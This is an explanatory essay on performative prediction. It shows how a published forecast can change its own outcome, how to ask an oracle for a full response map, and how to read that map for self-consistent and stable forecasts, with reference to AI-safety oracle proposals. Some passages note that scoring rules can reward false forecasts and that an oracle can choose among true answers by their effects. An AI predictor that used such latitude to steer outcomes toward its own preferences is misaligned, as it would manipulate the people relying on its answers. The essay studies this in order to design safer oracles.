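# Asking a predictor how the outcome depends on its own forecast, and using the answer to plan

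## Why a published forecast can have several true values

A performative forecast is a forecast that influences the thing it forecasts. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto that road and helps fill it. A central bank that predicts a recession may help cause one, because firms cut their spending when they hear the forecast. Economists have argued about such forecasts since the 1920s, and a small field of machine learning called performative prediction has studied them since 2020. They also matter for an old proposal in AI safety, which is to build an oracle, or predictor, that only answers questions and takes no other action, in the hope that it will have no way to pursue aims of its own. People act on an oracle's answers, so the answers still affect what happens. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters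 on ForecastBench*, the best AI forecasters now probably match superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An optimistic answer brings in money and makes everyone work harder, which raises the chance of success, and a pessimistic one does the reverse. The oracle cannot simply look up the startup's chance of success and report it, because that chance depends on the report.

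An *announcement* is a forecast that its audience hears and may react to, and p is the announced probability. The *response map* R gives the outcome that would follow from each possible announcement. For the founder, that outcome is the startup's real chance of success. If R(0.4) = 0.31, then announcing 40 percent leaves the startup with a 31 percent chance. An announcement is a *self-consistent forecast* when it equals the outcome it produces, R(p) = p, so that it is true once made. Mathematicians call such a p a *fixed point* of R. When forecasts have no influence on the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather, R is flat. If the chance of rain is 0.4 whatever the forecaster announces, then 0.4 is the only true forecast.

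When R is not flat, a true forecast is harder to find because announcing a forecast can change the chance being forecast. Suppose the startup would have a 0.4 chance if the oracle kept quiet, which is Heitzig's baseline. If the oracle announces 0.4, investors are discouraged and the chance drops to 0.31. If it allows for their reaction and announces 0.31 instead, the chance drops to 0.23, and announcing 0.23 lowers it to 0.17. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern took the influence of forecasts on their own targets as proof that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy.

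### Simon's drawing

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private forecasts, which do not affect events, from public ones, and asked when a public forecast can change events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which may pull voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both papers showed that a true public forecast exists whenever the outcome has a lower and an upper limit and the response map is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

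Simon's argument for a single-number forecast can be shown on a graph. The announcement p runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the outcome R(p) runs from 0 to 1 up the side. A forecast is self-consistent where the graph of R meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because the outcome there equals the announcement. The graph starts on or above the diagonal, since R(0) can't be less than 0, and ends on or below it, since R(1) can't be more than 1. If R is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal at least once.

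R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If R is continuous, then by the intermediate value theorem R(p) = p for at least one p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the corresponding result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

The proof establishes that a true forecast exists, whether or not repeated corrections ever settle on one. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck read it as requiring the corrections to settle, which *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) calls an "admittedly tempting mistake". Suppose that forecasting a traffic jam with probability p produces a jam with probability 1 − p, because drivers avoid a road with a bad forecast and crowd onto one with a good forecast. A forecaster who starts at 0.4 finds that the probability is 0.6, and when he corrects his forecast to 0.6, the probability becomes 0.4. His corrections alternate between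 these two values forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be true as soon as he announced it.

To announce 0.5 straight away, though, the forecaster has to know R. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this requires knowing everything that drives the audience's behaviour, including how far the audience believes him. So there may be a true public forecast that no one is able to find.

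### One crossing, several, or none

The number of times the graph meets the diagonal, and so the number of self-consistent forecasts, depends on how strongly the audience reacts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that there is exactly one self-consistent forecast if the reaction is weak enough that changing the forecast always changes the outcome by at most some fixed fraction (less than one) of that amount.

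A stronger self-fulfilling reaction can bend the graph into an S that meets the diagonal several times. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response map in the example, any of the forecasts 10, 60 or 90 percent would come true if published, even though the bank's finances are the same in each case.

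There may also be no true forecast if R jumps. Suppose a rival controls whether the event happens, reads the forecast first, and wants to discredit the oracle. He makes the event happen if the forecast is below 0.5 and prevents it otherwise. R is then 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0 for all others, so its graph jumps across the diagonal without touching it, and any forecast the oracle announces is false. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this case to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first, and thought it had little practical importance. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, disagrees, and imagines wheat growers under a price cap who hold back their crop to prove the ministry's economist wrong and get the cap raised.

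Harel also gives more ordinary reasons why R might not be continuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. People who hear a forecast of 42.8752 percent treat it as 43. Shops charge $39.99 because demand seems to fall abruptly at $40. One critic Harel cites suspected that the 1954 theorem might be correct but apply to nothing.

That seems too pessimistic for the founder's case. The objection about voters applies when the forecast is of a count, but a probability can take any value from 0 to 1, even if the event itself is a plain yes or no. Rounding turns R into a step function, but if the steps are small, the best announcement is off by no more than a small step. An investor who puts in money only at forecasts of 0.5 or above makes R jump upwards, and an upward jump cannot carry the graph from above the diagonal to below it. If R never falls as p rises,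 the Knaster–Tarski theorem, on which Heitzig builds, guarantees a fixed point even if R has jumps. So a shortage of true forecasts is mainly a problem for forecasts that defeat themselves, whereas the founder's problem is having too many.

Even against the hostile rival, a forecaster who randomises can match outcomes on average. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that this is always possible, however sharply the outcome's response to the forecast jumps. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.5 half the time and slightly less than 0.5 the other half, and the event happens after only one of the two. The announcements average about 0.5 and the event happens half the time, but each announcement is off by about 0.5. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every test of this averaging kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

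### The startup in numbers

Heitzig gives the founder's story an explicit response map, which he calls g:

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

Heitzig chose the formula to put the crossings where he wanted them, not from measurements of real investors. The long product is the difference between g(p) and p. Between 0 and 1 it is zero only at p = 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so these are the three self-consistent forecasts. For p = 0.4, the product of the first three factors is 0.3 × (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.06 and the last factor is about −1.53, so g(0.4) is about 0.4 − 0.092 = 0.308.

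| Announcement p | Outcome g(p) | g(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.050 | +0.050 |
| **0.1** | **0.100** | **0 (stable crossing)** |
| 0.2 | 0.153 | −0.047 |
| 0.3 | 0.221 | −0.079 |
| 0.4 | 0.308 | −0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | −0.083 |
| 0.6 | 0.542 | −0.058 |
| 0.7 | 0.674 | −0.026 |
| **0.8** | **0.800** | **0 (unstable crossing)** |
| **0.9** | **0.900** | **0 (stable crossing)** |
| 1.0 | 0.950 | −0.050 |

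If the oracle announces any chance between 0.1 and 0.8, the startup's actual chance ends up lower than announced. Between 0.8 and 0.9, where the table has no row, the actual chance ends up slightly higher. For example, announcing 0.85 produces a chance of about 0.855.

The words "stable" and "unstable" describe what happens after a small mistake when the oracle forecasts repeatedly, each time announcing the outcome that its last announcement produced. The slope of g at a crossing is the factor by which a small error changes in each round. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so the error roughly halves: an announcement of 0.12 leads to 0.110 and then to 0.105. At 0.9 the slope is about 0.79 and the error shrinks by a fifth. A fixed point to which re-forecasting returns in this way is a *stable fixed point*. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, and errors grow. An announcement of 0.78 leads to 0.776,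 then 0.772, and in the end all the way down to 0.1, while 0.82 climbs to 0.9. The middle crossing is a watershed. The baseline of 0.4 lies on its lower side, so the oracle that kept correcting itself was on its way to 0.1. (For response maps that slope downwards the same test applies to the size of the slope, ignoring its sign. The road with the traffic jams has a slope of exactly −1, and there the error neither grows nor shrinks.)

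Although 0.8 is unstable, it is as true as the others. If the oracle announces 0.8 once, the startup's chance is 0.8, and if it announced 0.78 instead, it would be wrong by less than half a percentage point. Instability matters when forecasts come in a series, each based on the last. The word "stable" has a different meaning in machine learning. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, call a model "performatively stable" when it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. That corresponds to being a fixed point, so in their sense 0.8 is stable too.

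### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

We could try to single out one of the three values by grading the oracle with a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced a standard one, now called the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the startup succeeds and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it fails, so when 0.9 is the true chance the expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. As long as forecasts cannot affect events, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. Rules with this property are called *proper*.

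For the startup, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of 0.09. The forecast of 0.8 is just as true but gets a worse score, 0.16, because it leaves the result more uncertain. The scoring rule also no longer guarantees honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that once forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is in general not self-consistent. For example, a forecast of 0 for the startup is false, since the real chance is then 0.05, but its expected score is 0.05, which is better than that of any true forecast.

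Under one of the two tied forecasts, the founder's company will almost certainly fail, and under the other it will almost certainly succeed. An oracle instructed only to tell the truth may announce either one. Heitzig points out that in choosing, the oracle makes a decision about her world on grounds that her question didn't supply. Researchers have proposed fixed rules for making that decision, and the founder could make it herself if she could see all of g.

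## Asking for the whole map instead of one forecast

The founder can take the choice among 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 away from the oracle by changing her question. She asks "How likely would my startup be to succeed if you announced 10 percent?" instead of "How likely is my startup to succeed?" She then asks the same about 20 percent and so on up the scale, and also asks how likely success would be if the oracle announced nothing. Each of these questions has only one true answer, while the original has three. For example, if the oracle announces 40 percent, the chance is 31 percent. Together the answers make up the response map.

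The entry for silence gives the startup's chance without any forecast, which is 0.4 in the example. Some researchers have proposed asking oracles only for this number, by asking how likely the event is if nobody ever learns the answer. Heitzig objects that the founder makes this condition false by reading the reply, so the reply doesn't describe her actual situation. The objection matters less when silence is one entry among many, because the founder can publish nothing, and the entry for silence then applies to the investors.

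### The announcement as an intervention

An oracle could get the whole map wrong by treating its own forecast as evidence about the startup it is forecasting. Suppose half of all startups are strong and succeed 60 percent of the time, the other half are weak and succeed 20 percent of the time, and a glowing forecast adds 10 percentage points in either case. So far the oracle has given glowing forecasts only to strong startups, and 70 percent of those succeeded. A founder who doesn't know which kind of startup she has asks how likely she would be to succeed if she got a glowing forecast. The right answer is 50 percent, because her chance is 40 percent without the forecast and the forecast adds 10 points. An oracle that looks up what usually followed its glowing forecasts will answer 70 percent, because it counts the forecast as evidence that her startup is strong, even though giving the forecast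 wouldn't make a weak startup strong.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes these two questions. P(success | announce q) is the chance of success when the oracle happens to announce q. P(success | do(announce q)) is the chance of success when somebody sets the announcement to q, regardless of what the oracle would have announced. The response map is R(q) = P(success | do(announce q)).

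Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make this kind of question a requirement for a proposed oracle called Scientist AI. Their notation separates Q, the trained predictor's estimate, from Q̃, the answer that the system actually releases. Requirement 3.28 is that the predictor must learn to answer queries of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)).

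In words, this asks how likely y is, given the background x, if the system releases q as its answer to the question "how likely is a, given b?" For the founder, x is what the oracle knows about her startup and y is the startup's success. The released answer is a forecast of that same success, so

R(q) = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Since y and a can differ, she can also ask how a forecast of success would affect something else, such as the number of engineers who accept her job offers.

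Bengio and colleagues specify that a do() clause may change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past. The founder can check this by asking how many customers she had last year if the oracle now announces 10 percent, and then asking again with 90 percent. If the two estimates differ, the oracle is treating its announcement as evidence about the past, and she shouldn't trust the map.

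The requirement also covers training. Developers may train the predictor on simulated chains of events that include a released answer, but no training signal may pass back through that answer into Q. Otherwise training might favour answers because of their effects. To teach the predictor how announcements affect outcomes, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a forecast affects its own target and adding the results to the training data. They haven't tested this on a trained system, and they concede that their formal language doesn't yet include do() queries.

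Besides numbers, Q̃ can take the value "noprediction", which means that the system withholds its answer. The design already needs this case for safety, because its guardrail compares the predicted harm from releasing an answer with the predicted harm from withholding it.

The finished map then shows which forecasts are self-consistent. Definition 3.41 of the same paper requires a released forecast to satisfy q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)), or R(q) = q. This equation may have several solutions or none, and a scaffold, an explicit program around the predictor, decides which value to release. The predictor never has to solve the equation, because each query already fixes q.

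### A map where no forecast can come true

A response map exists even when no forecast is self-consistent. The hostile rival can make any single forecast false, but the map of his reactions is still true: the outcome is 1 if the announced forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Well-meaning people can produce almost the same map. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which policy makers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens, so a forecast above one half is followed by no outbreak and any other forecast is followed by one.

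Boeken and colleagues solve the problem by conditioning on what people do about the forecast instead of on the forecast itself. For example, a forecaster says there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it. Policy makers read this and order distancing, and the statement is still true. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it projects temperatures for several air pollution scenarios. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast of this kind is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition blocks every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay home voluntarily, conditioning on the official policy isn't enough.

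The response map needs no such assumption, because it conditions on the announcement itself and so includes all of the announcement's effects. But the founder can't simply publish the map. Each entry gives the outcome if investors hear only one number, so it may not hold once they have seen the whole map. A forecast conditional on the investors' decisions ("this is the chance if you fund the company, and this is the chance if you don't") could be published safely, provided that it affects the startup only through those decisions.

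### One predictor for many goals

School districts in the United States use early-warning systems that estimate each student's chance of graduating, so they can help those at risk. If a system gives a student a poor chance and the school helps her graduate, the estimate looks like a mistake. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, start from this example and look for a predictor that serves both people who want accurate forecasts and people who want more graduates.

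Their predictor p(x, ŷ) takes two inputs, a description x of the individual and the announcement or decision ŷ about that individual. The output is the probability that the outcome happens, so for a fixed student it is a response map. The user supplies the goal afterwards, as a *loss function* ℓ(x, ŷ, y). This is a number for how bad it is to have chosen ŷ for x when the outcome was y, with y = 1 for graduating and y = 0 for not graduating. The best decision for that loss is the ŷ that minimises

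p(x, ŷ) · ℓ(x, ŷ, 1) + (1 − p(x, ŷ)) · ℓ(x, ŷ, 0).

Suppose the school can announce that a student has either a 90 percent or a 30 percent chance of graduating. If it announces 90 percent, nobody tutors her and her real chance is 55 percent. If it announces 30 percent, she gets a tutor and her real chance is 80 percent. Three districts with different goals would use these probabilities as follows.

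| What the district counts as a loss | Expected loss, announcing 90% | Expected loss, announcing 30% | Better announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the forecast | 0.37 | 0.41 | 90% |
| 1 if the student fails to graduate | 0.45 | 0.20 | 30% |
| The same, plus 0.3 for the cost of tutoring | 0.45 | 0.50 | 90% |

If a district changes its mind about the cost of tutoring, it can redo the arithmetic without retraining the predictor. A system built to minimize squared error would leave this student without a tutor, even though neither forecast is close to the truth.

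Anyone who knew the true probabilities could compute the best decision for every loss. Kim and Perdomo assume that the true function may be too complicated to learn, so they define a weaker goal, called a *performative omnipredictor*. Given a collection of losses, a collection of competing decision rules, and a tolerance ε, a predictor meets this goal if, for every loss in the collection, the decisions computed from it have an average loss at most ε above that of the best competing rule.

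Their first theorem shows that such a predictor always exists and need not be large. Its size depends on how hard the losses and the competing rules are to compute, on the number of possible announcements and on ε, but not on how complicated the world is. This holds even if the losses conflict, as when one rewards graduation and another rewards dropping out.

The second theorem shows that an algorithm can learn the predictor from a moderate number of examples, provided that the announcements in those examples were assigned at random. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of losses and competing rules. The algorithm also needs an ordinary machine-learning method that can find the best competing rule when different mistakes carry different penalties.

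Random assignment prevents the mistake the oracle made with the strong startups. In ordinary school records, the students with poor forecasts were mostly struggling already, so the records mix the effect of the forecast with the reasons for it. If the school picks each student's announcement by lottery, similar students receive different announcements, so the difference in their results comes from the announcement. One such trial also removes the need to try each competing rule in turn.

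The proof uses two tests. The predictor must estimate the average loss roughly correctly for every competing rule, and also for the rules computed from the predictor itself. If it passes both, a computed rule does about as well in reality as the predictor estimates. The predictor estimates that no competing rule does better, and its estimates for the competing rules are also about right, so no competing rule can do much better in reality. The algorithm looks for a test that the current predictor fails, corrects the predictor, and repeats until it finds no failures.

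The guarantee is about averages over a population, so the predictor can pass every test and still give wrong probabilities for a particular student. These theorems therefore help the founder, with her single startup, less than they help a school district. An omnipredictor trained on thousands of startups would make good announcements on average, but its map for her company might still be poor.

Kim and Perdomo assume that outcomes are yes or no (they think an extension to other outcomes is possible but technical) and that the list of possible announcements is finite. An announcement may change what happens to a student but not who the students are, so the theory leaves out families who move to another district because of a school's forecasts. They also assume that each student's outcome depends only on the announcement about that student, which fails if the school labels so many students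 as at risk that it runs out of tutors. A third theorem allows the mix of students to change for reasons unrelated to the forecasts.

The random data may be hard to get, too. A school would have to tell some promising students that they are likely to fail, and some struggling students that they are doing fine. People may also respond to forecasts differently in a trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that an experiment's design can change how much an algorithm influences decision makers, which distorts the measured effect.

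### What the request must specify

The founder has six things to settle when she asks "What would happen if you announced q?", because the oracle will have to fill in whatever she doesn't specify.

| Choice | What to settle | A version for the founder |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | The numbers, the wording, the speaker, and what counts as silence | "The oracle gives this company a q percent chance", for each q on a list, and no statement at all |
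| Outcomes | Events that somebody will measure | Whether the company makes a profit in 2028, and how much money it raises |
| Time horizon | The date of the announcement and the date for checking each outcome | Announcement on 1 March 2027, funding after six months, profit at the end of 2028 |
| Audience | Who hears the announcement, and what else they know | Twelve named investors, who don't see the map |
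| Precision | The spacing of the announcements and the accuracy of the entries | Every 5 points, and every point from 75 to 95 |
| Uncertainty | How far each entry might be off | A low and a high estimate for each entry |

The outcome needs the most careful wording, because a forecast can't be checked if nobody measures what it predicts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested AI forecasts of economic experiments using questions that specified the treatment, the outcome, the people studied, the period and the unit of measurement wherever the research plans gave them. AI models extracted 14,103 such questions from the plans of 39 studies, but Vivalt could match only 5,307 of them to a result in the finished papers. Vivalt also found that forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions.

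Announcing a forecast affects the outcome less when the horizon is short. Investors can't change a company's revenue much in a week, so a map for next week's revenue would be nearly flat. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short horizons because new health measures would not affect the numbers that soon.

If the investors know that the founder consulted an oracle, a refusal to publish may alarm them, and the entry for "no statement" will be lower than if they had never heard of it. The founder has also read the whole map, and a discouraging entry might make her work less hard whatever she publishes. This brings back a smaller version of the original problem, because the entries now depend on how she reacts to them. She could reduce this problem by letting someone outside the company read the map for her.

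If the announcements are too far apart, the founder can miss self-consistent forecasts. With the startup's response map and steps of 25 points, she would get this:

| Announcement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 41.7% |
| 75% | 73.9% |
| 100% | 95.0% |

The outcome is higher than the announcement only at 0 percent. The map therefore seems to cross the diagonal once, between 0 and 25 percent, and there is no sign of the self-consistent forecasts at 80 and 90 percent.

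Small errors in the entries can also hide self-consistent forecasts. For announcements between 80 and 90 percent, the resulting chance is less than half a percentage point above the announced one. If every entry were half a point too low, the map would show no self-consistent forecast in that range. This would do the founder little harm if she had the map, because she would still see that announcing 90 percent leads to a chance of 89.5 percent. If she had asked only for a list of self-consistent forecasts, the same error would have removed two of the three.

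The request has to ask about uncertainty separately because each entry is already a probability. An entry such as "If you announce 40 percent, the chance is 31 percent" could rest on detailed knowledge of the investors or on a guess. A low and a high estimate for the entry would help her tell which.

### How well AI systems answer such questions

An AI system that matches the best human forecasters on ordinary questions may still produce an inaccurate response map. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) compares forecasting models on how well they predict the effect of a change in price. More data improved the models' ordinary forecasts, but it improved their estimates of the effect of price only when prices in the data did not respond to demand. Shops often raise prices when they expect to sell more, so a model trained on their records has trouble separating the effect of price from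 that of demand. A model pretrained for causal questions did no better than the others. The paper concludes that ranking models by forecast accuracy alone can favour those that are worst at questions about interventions.

The best models do much better when the question describes a planned experiment in detail. A treatment's effect is the difference between the outcomes with and without it, so predicting the effect amounts to predicting the gap between two entries of a response map. Vivalt gave AI models without web access the plans of economic experiments, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

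The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the measured outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The models' stated uncertainty was also fairly reliable. Their 80 percent intervals contained the reported result 75 to 83 percent of the time, except for those of the older GPT-5.1, which contained it 65 percent of the time.

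Those forecasts are good, but perhaps not good enough to find the founder's upper crossings. For an event with a chance of about 85 percent, 0.053 standard deviations is about two percentage points, four times the margin by which the founder's map rises above the diagonal. The models probably also did better on Vivalt's sample than they would on other studies, because she needed studies with detailed plans, and those may be the easiest to predict. The studies tested interventions such as new prices or school phone bans, whereas the founder is asking about the effect of the oracle's own forecast.

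Ordinary forecasting tests can't score "what if" questions directly, since only one history happens. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations develop over hundreds of turns. They save a game at turn 60, change one thing, and let the altered game run on. A model reads a report on the original game and forecasts what happens after the change, and the researchers score the forecast against the altered game. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

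All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered games better when they knew about the change. Their Brier scores improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In a separate run, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 an "if" clause that changed nothing, and its score barely changed (0.165 against 0.169). With the real switch to a republic it scored 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 percent. So the model was reacting to the content of the condition, but its forecasts of the altered world were poor. Lee and colleagues present the pilots as demonstrations, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

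The founder will usually want entries for announcements that nobody in her position has made before. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. It uses data from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with added known rules for how conditions such as demand affect the quantity to be forecast. Each of its 37,665 tasks shows a model past events in which the conditions changed, then has it forecast the quantity under a new event that either repeats conditions from the history or pushes them beyond anything in it.

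Ashok and colleagues measured skill as the improvement over repeating the last value. Claude Opus 4.8 was best overall, at 72.5 percent. Every system they tested scored between 48 and 85 percent on repeated conditions, but scores fell to between −7 and 50 percent on new ones. Linear regression fell furthest, from 49 to −7, doing worse than repeating the last value. A longer history of events helped, especially with new conditions. This suggests that the founder can trust entries near announcements similar companies have made more than entries at the extremes, though she will see at most one entry tested.

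Some forecasting errors can be found before the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probabilities of many related events in stock-market data. They then calculated how much a gambler could win by betting against those probabilities, whatever the market did. Coherent probabilities would allow no such guaranteed profit, but the models' answers did, and the profit grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

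The founder can apply the same idea to each row of her map. In the row where the oracle announces 90 percent, for example, her chance of making a profit in 2028 can't be higher than her chance of still being in business that year. If the oracle's answers break such a rule, she knows before publishing anything that at least one of them is wrong.

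## Reading the map and choosing a forecast to publish

Suppose the founder has asked for an entry at every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and suppose for now that every entry is right. She can publish any of the 101 forecasts or none. To read the map, she adds a column for the outcome minus the announcement. The difference is zero at 10, 80 and 90 percent, so those forecasts would come true. It is positive from 0 to 9 percent, negative from 11 to 79, positive from 81 to 89, and negative from 91 to 100.

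The entries in a real map are estimates, and perhaps no row will have a difference of exactly zero. If so, she looks for two neighbouring rows where the difference changes sign from one to the next. If the outcome doesn't jump between those rows, there is a self-consistent forecast between them.

### Following a forecast that is slightly off

The signs also show which forecasts are stable. If an oracle keeps announcing the outcome of its last forecast, its forecasts rise where the difference is positive, because the outcome is higher than the announcement, and fall where the difference is negative. The founder can follow this by hand by looking up the outcome of announcing 75 percent, then the outcome of announcing that outcome, and so on.

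| Round | Starting from 75% | Starting from 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 30.7% | 88.8% |
| 15 | 10.9% | 89.6% |

Two forecasts that began ten points apart are 58 points apart after ten rounds. The lower one eventually settles at 10 percent and the higher one at 90.

Reading the signs is enough here because the outcome never falls when the announcement rises. Any announcement between 80 and 90 percent has an outcome higher than itself, but no higher than 90 percent, because announcing 90 percent gives an outcome of 90 percent. The same is true of the next forecast, so the sequence climbs towards 90 without passing it. On a map that slopes steeply downwards, the oracle could overshoot a crossing and land further away on the other side, so the founder would have to follow the sequence itself.

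Re-forecasting is not guaranteed to settle. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies the same process in machine learning, where a developer retrains a model on data that its last version helped to produce. The process always settles if a number called ρ is below 1. For a single probability graded by squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the response map, ignoring its sign. The founder's map has a slope of about 1.33 near 66 percent, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Re-forecasting still settles in her case, but only because the map always rises.

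Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that when a model has many parameters and ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known fast method. The founder can find her crossings by looking down a column because she is forecasting one number. If she wanted a joint forecast of fifty prices that influence one another, there would be too many possible announcements to list.

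None of this matters if she makes only one announcement, on 1 March. But if she publishes a new forecast every month, each based on the effect of the last one, forecasts that start at 75 percent will fall to about 31 percent by the following January.

### Better outcomes than the truth can bring

The best outcome on the map comes from announcing that success is certain, which gives the founder a 95 percent chance. That is five percentage points more than any true forecast can give her. But the announcement is false, because the company will still fail one time in twenty.

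Some false forecasts are further from the truth than others, and the map shows how much each exaggeration raises her chance. If she announces 93 percent, her chance is about 92 percent, which is two points above the best true forecast, and she has exaggerated by less than one point. Announcing 100 percent instead adds less than three points to her chance but more than four to the exaggeration. The gain also fades if she updates the forecast. After she announces 100 percent, the next forecasts are 95 and 93.3 percent, and later ones fall back toward 90.

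The map is just as useful to someone who wants the company to fail. A rival who controlled the announcement would publish a forecast of 0 percent, which would lower the company's chance of success to 5 percent.

By ordinary standards the map also has more than three true forecasts. Every announcement from 80 to 90 percent produces an outcome within half a point of itself, and nobody would call a forecast of 85 percent false because the real chance was 85.5. In that range the founder can nearly choose her company's chance by announcing it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes the extreme case, in which an oracle is asked what answer is about to appear on its own screen. Whatever it displays is true, so if the answer has further effects, the oracle can choose the answer whose effects it prefers.

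### How far to trust the upper crossings

So far the entries have been exact. Between the crossings at 80 and 90 percent, the outcome is at most 0.46 points above the announcement, so an error of half a point in the entries can hide those crossings or show crossings that don't exist.

She can work out how far a smaller error moves each crossing. Suppose every true outcome is higher than the map shows by a small amount e. The new crossing is where R(p) + e = p. Near an old crossing c, where the map has slope s, R(p) is about c + s(p − c). Putting this into the equation gives

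p − c ≈ e / (1 − s).

The slope s at 10 percent is 0.49, so the crossing there moves by about twice the error. At 90 percent the slope is 0.79, and the crossing moves by about five times the error. At 80 percent the slope is 1.17, which makes 1 − s negative, so the crossing moves by about six times the error in the opposite direction. If the true outcomes are half a point higher than shown, the self-consistent forecasts are about 11, 77 and 92 percent. If the true outcomes are lower than shown, the upper two crossings move towards each other. They meet near 85 percent when the error reaches 0.46 points. Beyond that they vanish, and the only self-consistent forecast left is about 9 percent.

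The effect on the founder again depends on how often she publishes. If the true outcomes are half a point lower than shown, a single announcement of 90 percent still works almost as well. In a series, the forecast no longer stays at 90 percent, but it falls very slowly because the outcome is only slightly below the announcement near 85 percent. It takes about a hundred rounds to fall below 80 percent, which is more than eight years of monthly forecasts.

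She should expect an error of about two points from the newest model in Vivalt's tests. If the true outcomes are two points lower than shown, a single announcement of 90 percent still gives her an 88 percent chance. But a series of announcements that starts at 90 percent falls below 80 in six rounds and then keeps falling to under 10. So she can rely on the map to estimate the effect of one announcement of 90 percent, but not to show that 90 percent is stable.

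### A map with no true forecast

Now take a student who asks an oracle for her chance of passing an exam. If she hears a figure below 50 percent, she takes fright, studies hard and passes with a probability of 0.8. If she hears 50 percent or more, she relaxes and passes with a probability of 0.3. The response map is

R(p) = 0.8 if p is below 0.5, and 0.3 otherwise.

The outcome is 31 points above the forecast when the forecast is 49 percent, and 20 points below it when the forecast is 50 percent. The outcome jumps between these two forecasts, so the difference changes sign without passing through zero, and no forecast in between is true. Ismael's example is a box that flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red. Anyone could build one, and no amount of information would let a predictor give the box a correct forecast.

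The student's teacher can still learn a lot from the map. Only two outcomes are possible, and announcing any figure below 50 percent leads to the better one. A teacher who wants the student to pass therefore knows which announcements will help, but also that all of them are false.

A teacher who wanted the forecast to be as accurate as possible would announce 50 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that when no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold around the predictor can release one that roughly minimises the gap between the announcement and its outcome. For announcements below 50 percent, the gap is always more than 30 points. From 50 percent upwards, it is the announcement minus 30, so it is smallest at 50 percent, where it is 20 points. The student relaxes when she hears this forecast, and her chance of passing is 30 percent instead of the 80 percent it would have been with a forecast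 of 49 percent.

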